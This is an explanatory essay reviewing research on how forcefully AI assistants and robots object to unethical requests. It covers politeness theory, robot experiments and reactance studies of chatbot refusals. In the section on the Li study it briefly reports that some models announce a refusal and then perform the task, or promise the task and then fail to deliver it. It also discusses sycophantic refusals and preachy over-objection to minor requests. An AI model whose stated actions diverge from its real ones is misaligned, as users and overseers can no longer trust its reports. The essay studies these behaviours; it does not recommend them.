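# How strongly an AI assistant should object to an unethical request

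## What makes one objection stronger than another?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to answer requests in ordinary language. Most requests are harmless, but some people want help with something wrong, such as forging a document or cheating a relative. Companies train their assistants to refuse some of these requests, and the wording of a reply can range from a mild question to open condemnation. For about half a century, linguists have studied how people refuse and criticise one another. Roboticists began studying the same problem for machines in the 2010s, and the work on chatbots is more recent.

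An objection is anything the assistant says that marks a request as ethically wrong or doubtful, whether or not the assistant then helps. An objection's force is its strength.

Unethical requests differ in severity, meaning how wrong or harmful the requested act is. Suppose a man applying to rent a flat asks an assistant to write a reference in his old landlord's name, saying that he always paid on time. He actually paid late several times, and the old landlord will not vouch for him. The new landlord would rely on the letter and might lose money, though the applicant may also badly need somewhere to live. A milder request comes from a user who wants "sales assistant" changed to "sales manager" on a CV. A more serious one comes from a user who has the password to an elderly aunt's bank account and asks how to move her savings out before she or the bank notices.

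### Whether to help, what to judge, how to word it

When the man asks for the false reference, the assistant must decide whether to write the letter, what verdict to convey (its judgement of how wrong the request is), and how forcefully to convey it. Because these are three separate choices, its options don't fit on a single scale from cheerful help to furious refusal.

Even when deciding whether to help, the assistant has a middle option, partial compliance, where it gives the safe or general part of what the user asked for and withholds the harmful part. Here, it might provide the usual layout of a landlord's reference and leave the facts blank.

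In robotics, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) treats when to reject a command and how to phrase the rejection as separate problems. The most careful separation for chatbots so far is in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 3,200 replies from 16 language models to 200 harmful requests. The study first recorded what each reply did, then, for refusals only, its reason and wording. The first stage had to ignore what the reply announced, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then carry out the task, or promise the task and then don't deliver it. This is a good reason to assess what a reply does separately from what it announces.

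Assistants often refuse a request without criticizing it. Li and colleagues found that 23% of the refusals they examined gave no reason. "I can't help with that" states no moral judgement, though the user may guess at one. A refusal that cites the company's rules ("my guidelines won't let me write this") gives a reason but still doesn't state the assistant's own judgement. The assistant states a moral judgement only when the reason it gives is that the act is harmful or wrong.

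An assistant can also help while objecting. It could change the job title on the CV and tell the user that the new one isn't accurate and that an employer may check it. The same data don't show how often assistants do this, because the coding of reasons and wording covered only refusals.

Force can also vary while the other two choices stay fixed. Suppose the assistant has decided against writing the reference and judges the request to be moderately wrong. It could reply, "I don't think I can write this one, since he hasn't agreed to it," or "This is fraud, and you know it." *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusal styles that researchers have catalogued, ranging from short, unexplained denials to open criticism of the request. The force of a refusal and the decision to refuse may also be partly separate inside the models. *There Is More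 to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three small open models, different internal refusal signals changed how the model refused more than whether it did.

### Face, and what threatens it

The second of those two replies feels much stronger, and the usual explanation comes from *Politeness*, by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1987). They set out to explain why speakers of very different languages soften their words in such similar ways. Their explanation is based on face, the public self-image that people want to keep up. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Telling a colleague that her report is dull damages her positive face, while telling her to stay late and rewrite it damages her negative face. The face threat of a remark is how much it damages either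 kind.

A refusal threatens both negative and positive face. It threatens the negative face of the man asking for the reference because it blocks his plan, and his positive face because he hoped the assistant would go along with what he wanted. The threat to positive face is greater when the refusal is a moral one. *Tact in Noncompliance*, by the roboticists Jackson, Wen and Williams, points out that rejecting a command on moral grounds expresses disapproval of the desire behind it. Li and colleagues note that suggestions and offers also put pressure on negative face, so even well-meant, good advice such as "why not write to the new landlord and explain the late payments?" is a small imposition.

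Brown and Levinson also gave a rule for how heavy a face-threatening act is. In symbols,

$$W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R$$

where $S$ is the speaker and $H$ the hearer. $D$ is the social distance between them, $P$ is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and $R$ is the size of the imposition, which depends on the kind of act and on the culture. *Keeping Up Appearances* (2020), a computational study of persuasion, illustrates the rule with an everyday contrast: refusing an order from one's superior is more threatening than asking a friend for some change. The heavier the act, the more a polite speaker will soften it, first with friendliness, then with deference, then with hints. Past some point the speaker says nothing at all.

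Walker, Cahn and Whittaker (1997), in *Improvising Linguistic Style*, turned the rule into a program for computer characters. Each term runs from 0 to 50, and the imposition is 5 for accepting a request and 40 for rejecting one. The program adds up the terms and chooses a style based on the total. It uses plain speech up to 50, wording that appeals to the hearer's wish for approval from 51 to 80, wording that protects the hearer's freedom from 81 to 120, and hints above 120. Between old friends, with a distance of 4 and no difference in power, a refusal scores 44 and comes out as a plain no. If the distance is 15 and the hearer's power is 10, the refusal scores 65 and appeals to the hearer's wish for approval. The paper's example of a refusal in that style is "I'm sorry, I can't. Normally I'd love to."

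That would be a bizarre reply to someone who plans to empty his aunt's bank account. One problem is that the program assigns every refusal the same value, 40, whatever the request. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the value should depend on content too, but that change would make matters worse. Accusing someone of theft is a far heavier act than quibbling about a job title, so a speaker who follows the rule would object more gently to more serious wrongs.

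The way out, I think most readers of the theory would agree, is to notice whom the rule describes.

The rule describes a speaker who wants to spare the hearer's face, but a speaker faced with a planned theft may have reasons not to. Jackson and colleagues warn that a robot that is too polite about a flagrantly immoral command risks implying that it tacitly approves. So the rule helps estimate how forceful a remark will seem to the hearer, but not how forceful it should be. Experiments can test whether people want stronger objections to more severe wrongs.

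The other two terms, power and distance, are hard to apply to an assistant. A user has some power because he can close the window or switch to a rival product, while the assistant controls whether the letter gets written. When Jackson and colleagues showed 58 American adults videos of a student making requests of a robot, the viewers rated the two as nearly equal in power, with the student having slightly more. The effect of distance is less clear. Fang and Zhao (2026), in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, review mixed findings on whether politeness increases with distance. In one account, people are least polite to intimates and near-strangers, and most polite to those they know moderately well. A first-time user of a chatbot is presumably a near-stranger, so on that account he would get less softening than the formula predicts.

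*Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) argues that the concept of face may suit the study of machines poorly, partly because face-saving strategies are verbal and machines also act without words, and partly because the theory is hard to turn into design rules. The first criticism hardly applies to an assistant that only writes. The second is fair, and the scoring program above illustrates it reasonably well. But the basic distinction between damaging someone's standing and restricting what they can do still holds, and it is enough to put objections in a rough order.

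### A ladder of six steps

The table gives one such order, with a sentence for each step that an assistant might use about the false reference.

| Step | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| 1. No comment | "Here is the letter." Or: "I can't help with that." |
| 2. A hedged question | "Has your old landlord perhaps agreed to put his name to this?" |
| 3. A stated concern | "I'm concerned that the new landlord would be relying on a letter your old one never wrote." |
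| 4. A refusal with a reason | "I won't write this, because your old landlord hasn't agreed to it." |
| 5. A statement that the act is wrong | "Forging a reference is dishonest." |
| 6. Blame of the person | "You should be ashamed of trying to trick someone like this." |

The ladder ranks what an assistant says, which doesn't fully determine what it does. The first step is the absence of an objection, which is compatible with either helping or refusing, and the next two steps also leave that choice open. The fourth step adds a refusal because refusing is itself a face threat, so a reason given with a refusal comes across as a stronger objection than the same reason attached to a finished letter. An assistant could call the forgery dishonest and then write it, though the user could reasonably find that odd.

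A question is a mild objection only if it is a sincere request for information. Landlords do sometimes ask a tenant to draft a letter for the landlord to sign, so if the user hasn't explained himself, the question at step two could clear the matter up. When a student wanted a robot to look for money in another student's wallet, Jackson and colleagues had the robot ask whether the student was sure about making such a request. The reply is phrased as a question but expresses disapproval. Viewers still rated it as less harsh than the alternative, "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" That comparison supports the distance between the lower and upper parts of the ladder. The exact order of the steps in between rests on politeness theory, and a badly worded concern could easily seem harsher than a well-worded refusal.

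The kind of reason given at step four matters a great deal. Fang and Zhao cite psychological research suggesting that reasons outside the speaker's control ("my car broke down") tend to defuse anger, while reasons that come down to choice ("I didn't want to go") tend to provoke it. In their own study, 100 Chinese university students wrote refusals for imagined situations and mostly gave reasons outside their control. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is to cite its guidelines. This is gentler on the user because it places the obstacle with the company, but Li and colleagues describe it as shirking responsibility for the refusal. Jackson and colleagues prefer an appeal to morality even where a robot could say it is unable to comply, because saying so may seem to condone the request. The sample sentence in the table is meant to avoid both problems by stating a fact about the letter.

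Objections shift from criticizing the act at the fifth step to criticizing the person at the sixth. Ordinary speech often mixes the two. The robot's rebuke about the wallet contains one sentence of each kind, and Li and colleagues use a single label, "negative stance", for replies that condemn the requested act and replies that condemn the intent behind it. The difference still matters to the person being criticized. A man can accept that forging a reference is dishonest and still think of himself as someone who was desperate and had a bad idea, but that is harder if he is told he should be ashamed.

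Blame, as a step on the ladder, means criticising the person for the request, beyond saying that the act is wrong. Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes it as a response to people on the basis of their wrong or objectionable actions, attitudes or character, and gives as a typical case someone who has been wronged and responds with resentment and a spoken rebuke. Philosophers disagree about whether the essential ingredient is a judgement, an emotion, a change in the relationship or an act of protest. A standard objection to the judgement view is that one can judge a person blameworthy without blaming him. For example, a criminal may see that his partner's scheme is wrong and admire the partner for it. Whichever theory is right, an assistant can judge the user's conduct harshly and keep that judgement out of the reply. Whether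 it should ever voice such a judgement is a moral question that the ladder doesn't settle.

### Reactance and sycophancy

An assistant can object too strongly or too weakly. Objecting too strongly risks what psychologists call reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when they think someone is threatening their freedom to choose. In the CV case, a user who gets a lecture on honesty over one word may type the word in himself and end up more annoyed than before. An assistant that objects too weakly risks sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good judgement.

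An assistant can be sycophantic even when it refuses. Li and colleagues list sample phrases for refusals that side with the user, including "There's nothing wrong with what you are proposing here." If an assistant said this to the man with his aunt's password and then declined because of company policy, it would protect her savings but mislead him about the ethics of his plan.

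## Do people want an objection to match the severity of the request?

Proportionality is the principle that more severe requests should meet stronger objections. A rebuke that suits a plan to empty an aunt's bank account would be too harsh for a request for a flattering job title. Wen and Williams (2022), who worked on expressing the principle mathematically in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, warn that a mismatch can make a robot's reply less effective and damage its rapport with people. The main experiments all come from Tom Williams's robotics laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines, and the objector is always a robot.

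### A hint and a wallet

Jackson and colleagues tested the principle in 2019 with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students the board game Battleship, in which each player hides a fleet from the other. When one student leaves the room to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replies with either a disapproving question or an open rebuke. Each of the 58 participants watched all four combinations of request and reply, in varying orders, and rated each one.

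Participants thought the wallet request was much more severe than the hint, though they also saw the hint as somewhat wrong. The robot's reply did not change how permissible the request seemed to them, although the researchers had expected a rebuke to make it seem less permissible.

Participants rated harshness from 0 ("not enough") to 100 ("too much"), so the ideal was 50. The paper reports its results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, and by convention anything between a third and 3 is inconclusive. There was overwhelming evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, with a Bayes factor of almost 89,000, but only weak evidence that the question was not harsh enough for the wallet, with a factor of 2.7. For the two matched pairs, the data slightly favoured the harshness being about right, with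 factors of 1.4 for the question about the hint and 3.0 for the rebuke about the wallet.

All four results are in the direction the principle predicts, but only one would convince a sceptic. The experiment firmly established that people object to a robot that scolds someone over something minor.

### Is gentleness the safer mistake?

The researchers also measured how much participants liked the robot after an introductory video and after each exchange. Average liking fell a little every time, but the drop was large enough to matter only when the robot rebuked the student for wanting a hint (a Bayes factor of 96). Answering the wallet request with only a question did not noticeably reduce liking. Jackson and colleagues inferred that it is better to err on the side of the gentler reply.

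That is sound advice for keeping a robot popular, but people can still like someone who objects too weakly. The same participants thought the robot was far too polite when it answered the wallet request with a question, scoring it 67 on a scale where 50 was ideal.

*Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) repeated the two requests with a smaller robot and 118 American participants. Participants again found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and this time they clearly found the question not harsh enough for the wallet. The evidence for excessive softness was, if anything, stronger. The t statistic, which measures how far an average lies from the ideal relative to its uncertainty, was 6.4 for the soft mismatch and 5.1 for the harsh one. The weak result in 2019 was therefore probably due more to the sample size than to people's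 tolerance of soft objections. Liking depended on the genders of the robot, the requester and the viewer as well as on what was said. Among the men, at least, liking again fell when the robot rebuked someone over the hint.

"Err towards gentleness" also leaves open how gentle to be, and people seem to want a moral reason even for lesser wrongs. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos of someone ordering a robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Viewers picked the refusal they preferred: a bare "I cannot do that", a moral reason, a practical reason (the robot would probably miss), or both reasons. With the empty cup, 84 of the 97 choices included the moral reason. With the hot coffee, 90 did, and the analysis gave extreme evidence that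 severity did not affect the choice.

This doesn't show that people want equally forceful objections to every request. The wording of the moral reasons already matched the severity of the order, from "kind of wrong" for the empty cup to "really wrong" for the coffee, so viewers couldn't choose a reason that didn't match. They also rated the empty-cup order 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness on average, so they didn't see it as trivial. We can only guess whether they would want a moral reason in an objection to one inflated word on a CV.

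Gentle replies may do harm that ratings of liking don't measure. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, found that a robot's clarifying questions about an immoral command can make people apply moral norms less strongly. In a survey about robots that respond to sexist language, reported by Mott (2024) in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, some people saw grounds for a stronger reply than the offence deserves when a proportionate one has no hope of doing any good or when somebody needs protecting.

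### Four requests, four replies

*What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) used four requests and four replies, which can show more about the middle of the range than two of each. The 31 participants, recruited at the researchers' university and aged 23 on average, each played Riley, who is building a circuit with a teammate called Sam and a talking robot. The robot keeps the time and can look up the codes that Sam and Riley need to collect their pay. While Sam is in the restroom, a laptop prompts the participant to ask the robot for something improper.

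Participants rated the wrongness of Riley's four requests to the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the request for Sam's paycode as the worst (5.9). The others were to cheat by taking five minutes off the team's time (5.2), to agree that Sam is unqualified for the task (5.1), and, as a joke, to pretend not to recognise Sam (3.8). Participants considered the cheating and the insult almost equally wrong.

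The robot's four replies represent the four strategies in Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness:

- The blunt reply ("bald on record" in the theory) softens nothing: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- The friendly reply ("positive politeness") appeals to the hearer's wish for approval. The robot calls Riley "friend", supposes that Riley is just impatient for Sam to return, and adds, "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
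- The formal reply ("negative politeness") protects the hearer's freedom by apologising and by presenting the objection as a general rule. The robot says that it is sorry and that it has a duty to point out that "on this team, we don't ask such things."
- The vague reply ("off-record") only hints: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

Each participant went through all sixteen combinations. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, then repeated the experiment online with 200 people, 188 of them North American. They watched short videos of Riley and the robot. Each person saw only four combinations, chosen so that every request and every reply appeared once.

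The table gives the average ratings for each reply, with the laboratory figure first and the online figure second. All scales run from 1 to 7. On the match scale, 4 means the reply was about as harsh as the request was wrong, and a lower figure means it was too polite.

| Reply | Harshness | Match | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 4.95 / 3.83 | 4.02 / 3.75 | 5.32 / 5.17 | 5.11 / 5.76 |
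| Friendly | 3.27 / 3.18 | 3.30 / 3.39 | 4.12 / 4.63 | 4.62 / 5.24 |
| Formal | 2.19 / 2.25 | 2.77 / 2.90 | 5.00 / 5.13 | 5.85 / 6.14 |
| Vague | 2.93 / 3.13 | 2.89 / 3.35 | 3.65 / 4.05 | 4.62 / 5.14 |

Effectiveness here is the participants' guess about whether the reply would deal with the request. Nobody measured whether it did.

In the harshness column, both groups of participants rated the formal reply as softer than the vague one, which is surprising because politeness theory treats hints as the softest wording. They rated the vague reply about as harsh as the friendly one, which included a jibe about getting written up. A robot's "What a thing to say" apparently sounds more disapproving than tactful. An assistant that hints at an objection to soften it may sound harsher than if it had apologised and cited a rule.

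The best reply differs across the other columns. The blunt reply came closest to matching what the requests deserved. Participants thought the robot's formal reply was too polite and the worst match, yet they rated it the most appropriate by a clear margin.

### The missing interaction

Both studies also produced a result that seems to count against proportionality. If people want force to match severity, the best-matched reply should presumably change with the request, with a blunt reply fitting the paycode and a gentler one fitting the prank. This would be a statistical interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Mott and colleagues found evidence against an interaction on the match scale. The laboratory data were about ten times more likely without an interaction than with one, and the online data about 22 times more likely. They concluded that their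 proportionality hypothesis had failed.

They suspected that their four requests were too similar. All four are things a teammate might say, whereas a loud sneeze would be far more benign and a slap far worse. A wider range might well have produced clearer results. But the way the scale works offers a simpler explanation, which makes the finding much less damaging.

Suppose a participant privately scores the severity of the request as $s$ and the harshness of the reply as $h$, and then reports the difference between them around the midpoint:

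$$r = 4 + (h - s)$$

This participant is judging only proportionality. Yet replacing the vague reply with the blunt one raises $r$ by the same amount whether Riley wants a paycode or a prank, so these ratings show no interaction, only two separate effects. Harsher replies raise the rating, and worse requests lower it. Both studies found both effects, with very large Bayes factors. An interaction would appear only in an analysis of how far each rating was from 4 in either direction, and the published tests used the ratings themselves.

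The harshness scale that Jackson and colleagues used in 2019 has the same structure, with its ideal at 50, and produced the same pattern of two separate effects and no interaction. They counted this pattern as support for proportionality because the well-matched pairs scored near the ideal, and it is hard to see why the same pattern should count against the principle five years later.

The overall averages also hide that the blunt reply is too harsh for the prank. If the two effects simply add, as the tests suggest, the published figures imply that its match score for the prank was about 4.7 in the laboratory and 4.3 online, which is slightly too harsh. For the paycode, the implied scores are 3.5 and 3.2, which is still too polite. The friendly reply would then fit the prank best in both studies. These are estimates from the averages, so no single one should carry much weight, but they suggest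 that the blunt reply fit best overall because most of the requests were fairly bad. The blunt reply also doesn't seem to have been very blunt, since the online ratings put it just on the polite side of the midpoint for harshness.

### Bounded proportionality

Mott and colleagues used the laboratory results to modify the principle, and they call the new version bounded proportionality. The robot should still object more forcefully to more severe requests, but only in clear, direct wording, without hints, slang or false intimacy. In practice, it chooses between two of the four replies, using the blunt one for moral wrongs with material consequences, such as taking the paycode or cheating, and the formal one for social wrongs that mostly hurt feelings, such as the insult or the prank.

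They based this policy on the ratings of effectiveness and appropriateness. On those scales a higher score is better, so a preference for matching should produce an interaction, and in the laboratory it did, with Bayes factors of 13 and 34. When Riley asked for the paycode, the blunt and formal replies were rated about equally appropriate (5.8 and 5.9), and the blunt one was rated somewhat more effective (5.8 against 5.3). When Riley insulted Sam, the two replies were rated equally effective, but the formal one was rated much more appropriate (5.7 against 4.5).

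The restriction to direct wording is better supported. Online participants again rated the blunt and formal replies as more effective than the friendly and vague ones, with even stronger evidence than before. A few mentioned the wording unprompted in their written comments, and one complained that they couldn't tell whether the robot had said yes or no.

That complaint also exposes a weakness in the design. Each strategy had only one sample reply, and the replies differ in more than directness. The vague one never refuses anything, so people had reason to doubt its effectiveness. The friendly one contains a sarcastic accusation, which friendliness doesn't require. The warm refusal that the program by Walker and colleagues produced in the same style would be wrong for a thief, but it is clear and isn't sarcastic. Participants may have disliked the sarcasm and the evasion but not the warmth.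 The experiments can't separate these effects because no reply was both warm and clear.

The evidence for varying the force of an objection is weaker. In the online study, the data on effectiveness were about eight times more likely without an interaction between violation and reply than with one, and the data on appropriateness were inconclusive. Mott and colleagues take this to mean that people preferred bounded proportionality whatever the violation. But a preference for direct wording across all violations supports only the "bounded" part of the idea. The "proportionality" part is that the best reply changes as the request gets worse, which requires the interaction that did not reappear. However, the online study was less able to detect an interaction, since no participant compared all four replies to the same request.

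The paper doesn't rule out a simpler policy of answering every request with the formal reply, a polite statement of a rule. It correctly notes that a robot that was always blunt would be less appropriate overall, but one that was always formal would do much better. In the laboratory, the formal reply had the highest average for appropriateness with all four requests, including the paycode, though it was somewhat less effective against the paycode and the cheating. Online, the blunt and formal replies were equally effective, and the formal one was more appropriate. On those figures, a designer who used the formal reply for everything would lose very little.

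Finally, the policy does not really separate requests by severity. Participants in both studies thought the cheating and the insult equally wrong, yet the policy assigns the blunt reply to one and the formal reply to the other. That would make sense if people wanted a softer response to social offences than to equally serious material ones. The laboratory ratings of appropriateness fit this idea. The online match ratings suggest the opposite, averaging 3.1 for replies to the insult and 3.6 for replies to the cheating, with strong evidence of a difference. People felt that the robot had been too lenient about the insult in particular, which is the offence for which the policy prescribes the more lenient reply.

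So the case for objecting more strongly to more serious requests rests mainly on the ratings of harshness and match. These show that people compare the reply with the request and can tell when the two are out of proportion. They show much less clearly how much people mind the mismatch, except when a robot objects harshly to a minor request.

### Bystanders, borrowed requests and a robot's voice

In the Battleship experiments and the online study, people judged an objection after watching someone else receive it. An observer has no plan at stake and may enjoy seeing a snoop told off. Someone who needs a false reference to get a flat has good reason to feel reactance, and a reply that an observer finds well judged could still infuriate him. The laboratory participants made the requests to the robot themselves, which brings them closer to a user's position. But they were playing a character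 and following prompts, sixteen times each, and had no real interest in getting what they asked for, such as Sam's paycode.

Participants who see several exchanges can also compare the replies with one another. Jackson and colleagues chose this design because, in earlier unpublished experiments, they had found such ratings difficult to interpret without a point of reference. Comparing replies helps people notice that a rebuke is harsher than a question. A user who gets one reply to one request has no other reply to compare it with and may be less sensitive to a small mismatch.

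The requests cover only part of the range that assistants receive. Sam might lose a payment or some dignity, which is far less serious than an elderly woman losing her savings. Even the prank averaged 3.6 to 3.8 out of 7 for wrongness, so designers can learn little from the studies about trivial requests, where an assistant is most likely to seem preachy. Neither study by Mott and colleagues included a reply that tells Riley to be ashamed, so their results can't show whether people would accept that kind of blame for a very serious wrong.

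A robot also has a body and a voice. Mott and colleagues think their robot may have delivered the vague reply without the light touch it needed, making it sound more passive-aggressive than they intended. Written text has no tone of voice, although readers still imagine one. The robot was also part of a team, where it kept the score and controlled access to the pay. Online participants wanted to know about its authority over Riley, among many other things besides severity. A chatbot usually deals with one person alone, and anyone in Sam's position is absent from the conversation.

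## How do people react when a chatbot criticises or refuses them?

The robot experiments mostly measured the reactions of onlookers, and people may react much worse to disapproval of their own plans. Psychologists have studied that reaction since 1966, when Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, and much of their evidence comes from health messages that urge people to drink less or give up smoking. More recently, researchers have asked chatbot users how they feel about refusals. Neither group has studied moral criticism directly, so applying their results to it requires some care.

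### From a threatened freedom to resistance

Reactance arises when a person perceives a threat to a freedom he believes he has. The man who wants a reference in his old landlord's name presumably thinks that how he presents himself to a new landlord is his to decide. If the assistant replies, "You must not send a letter like that," he may feel that it is trying to take the decision away from him. The assistant can't actually stop him from sending anything, but the theory requires only that he perceives a threat.

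The perceived threat then produces reactance: he gets angry and thinks of counterarguments, such as that the old landlord was unreasonable, everybody exaggerates on these forms, or a chatbot knows nothing about finding a flat. He also tries to get his freedom back. He might ignore the advice, or he might send the letter with more determination than before, which researchers call a boomerang effect.

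Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested the core of this sequence in a web experiment with 955 people and found strong evidence for it over the logical alternatives. *When Visual Communication Backfires* examined persuasive images. In its first study, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived threat went with a rise of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in reactance. The more reactance people felt, the less effective they thought the image was.

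Commands are the usual trigger for reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems threatened. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ donation campaigns, contrasts phrases such as "you must" and "you have to", which people often find restrictive, with "you could" and "consider".

### How much difference forceful wording makes

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Communication*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), the meta-analysis found that forceful messages made people feel that their choices were under threat. People who felt threatened were angrier and had more negative thoughts about the message, and people who reacted this way were less likely to agree with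 it or intend to change. The last link was fairly weak, and results varied widely between experiments.

Ma and colleagues sorted forceful wording into types, including imperatives, absolute claims, exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. The number of these features in a message did not predict how threatened people felt. A designer therefore can't predict how people will react to an objection by counting these features.

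A second meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), covers 33 studies from 28 articles. Across them, forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. A correlation of 0.21 means that a randomly chosen reader of a forceful message would be angrier than a randomly chosen reader of a mild one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. (This assumes groups of equal size and normally distributed scores.) The effect is real, but many people don't mind forceful wording.

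The cost to persuasion is probably smaller still. Anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion, and negative thoughts had one of −0.18. If forceful wording worked against persuasion only by making people angry, the effect of the wording on persuasion would be about

$$0.21 \times (-0.23) \approx -0.05.$$

This estimate is crude, because wording can persuade people or put them off in other ways. It may also overstate the effect of reactance, since people who already disagree with a message are more likely to get angry at it, which would produce some of the correlation even without reactance.

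Health messages also differ from ethical objections in that smokers mostly harm themselves, whereas the forged reference could cost the new landlord money. Petrova reports that Ma and colleagues deliberately left out studies of behaviour that benefits others, such as organ donation, because people's motives there might differ. Their meta-analysis therefore excludes the studies closest to the present subject. A few experiments on organ donation have also found that forceful wording leads to a sense of threat and then to reactance, but according to the organ donation study quoted above, the wording in one of them was extreme. It began with "Stop the denial!", which a company probably wouldn't let its assistant say.

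People may accept a restriction more readily when it protects someone else than when it protects only themselves, since few believe they are free to harm others. But unlike dietary advice, an objection on someone else's behalf implies that the user has behaved badly, which may make it harder to accept. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

### A chatbot that comments on dinner

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) applied reactance research to chatbots. Their 158 American participants each imagined two situations in which they meant to do something unwise or mildly antisocial. One involved their own diet, sleep or spending, and the other involved air travel, watering the garden with a hose or not voting. Participants typed their intention into a chat window, and the language model GPT-4o replied in one of three styles.

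The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite one made suggestions, for example by saying it respected the user's choice and asking whether they had considered a lighter meal. In the third style, which the study calls verbal leakage, the chatbot imitated a slip of the tongue by starting to express disapproval and then correcting itself. When a user planned to water the garden with a hose, for example, it remarked on the hose, hesitated and then suggested a watering can.

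The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The last two columns come from participants' written answers about what they would now do. The remaining participants said they would think about changing.

| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | No effect on plans | Would change plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 27% | 33% |
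| Slip of the tongue | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 40% | 22% |

The polite chatbot did best in every column, as reactance theory predicts. One participant said of the direct chatbot, "I don't want a technological parent." In an example of the boomerang effect, the same person wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the advice was correct.

Even so, people's anger at the direct chatbot was on average well below the midpoint of the scale, though they found it rude. The slip-of-the-tongue chatbot provoked about as much anger as the direct one, but participants found it more persuasive. Anger evidently isn't the only thing that determines whether a remark works, which fits the weak final link in the meta-analyses.

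Some participants called the polite chatbot bland or said they would forget its advice. A few thought it too soft, and others found it patronising. The slip-of-the-tongue chatbot divided people more sharply. Some enjoyed its sarcasm and liked that it held them to account, while one participant felt so shamed that they said they would probably skip the meal. *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, an experiment on vaccination messages, similarly found that jokes lowered reactance to the extent that people found them funny, but also raised it independently of that. An assistant that objects with a joke therefore risks increasing reactance if the user doesn't find it funny.

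The scenarios limit what the study can show about ethics. Nobody in them planned to deceive or steal, and few people would object to a burger on moral grounds. The instructions in the published examples also told participants that they had already decided to follow the advice, for instance after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, so the chatbot was reminding them of their own resolution. Someone who wants a forged reference has made no such resolution, and the assistant would be holding him to a standard he may not accept.

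People may react worse to commands about public issues than to commands about personal ones. Participants found the direct chatbot less persuasive about travel and voting than about their own health and money (2.39 against 2.84), and slightly more annoying, though the difference in anger was not statistically significant. Ethical objections also concern other people, so this is a reason for caution. But the complaints were largely about a machine telling people to vote, and people who dislike that may not mind a chatbot objecting to theft.

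The comparison between the styles wasn't entirely fair either. The researchers told the direct chatbot that it did not need to give reasons, but left the other two free to include them. Part of the advantage of politeness may therefore come from the explanations. For an assistant that always gives its reason, as at the fourth step of the ladder, the penalty for firm wording might be smaller than in the table.

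### Does a more human machine provoke more resistance?

Chatbots seem more human than printed leaflets, and it's unclear whether this helps. Cox and colleagues cite two robot studies with conflicting results. Ghazali and colleagues gave people dietary advice and found that commands provoked more reactance when shown as text on a screen than when given by a robot that used non-verbal cues. Roubroeks and colleagues gave advice on sustainability and found that more social machines provoked more reactance, especially when they used controlling language.

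The two studies may conflict because their topics differed. A friendly face could make an order about someone's own health seem caring, while an order to save energy for the public good could seem bossy, and bossier the more the machine resembles a person. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in other ways. A company shouldn't count on its assistant's warm personality to excuse an order.

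### What people dislike about being refused

An assistant can also annoy people by refusing to help. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) is some of the earliest work on how users react to this. It compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about things a model can't do and one about things its rules don't allow. Brief denials with no reason frustrated participants most and were rated less useful, appropriate and relevant. Participants generally appreciated the diverting style. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a similar pattern across several user studies, where people preferred explanations and alternatives over a bare refusal.

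Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) added the user's motive as a factor in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Their 480 participants each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, for a total of 3,840. Every request looked harmless, but the instructions gave participants a good or bad reason for making it. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone looking for jokes to use against a particular group.

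The chatbot either helped fully or refused in one of four ways: flatly, with an explanation, by declining and offering something related, or by giving a vague and general answer, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. Participants liked full help best, even when they were playing someone with a malicious purpose. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance best by a wide margin. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

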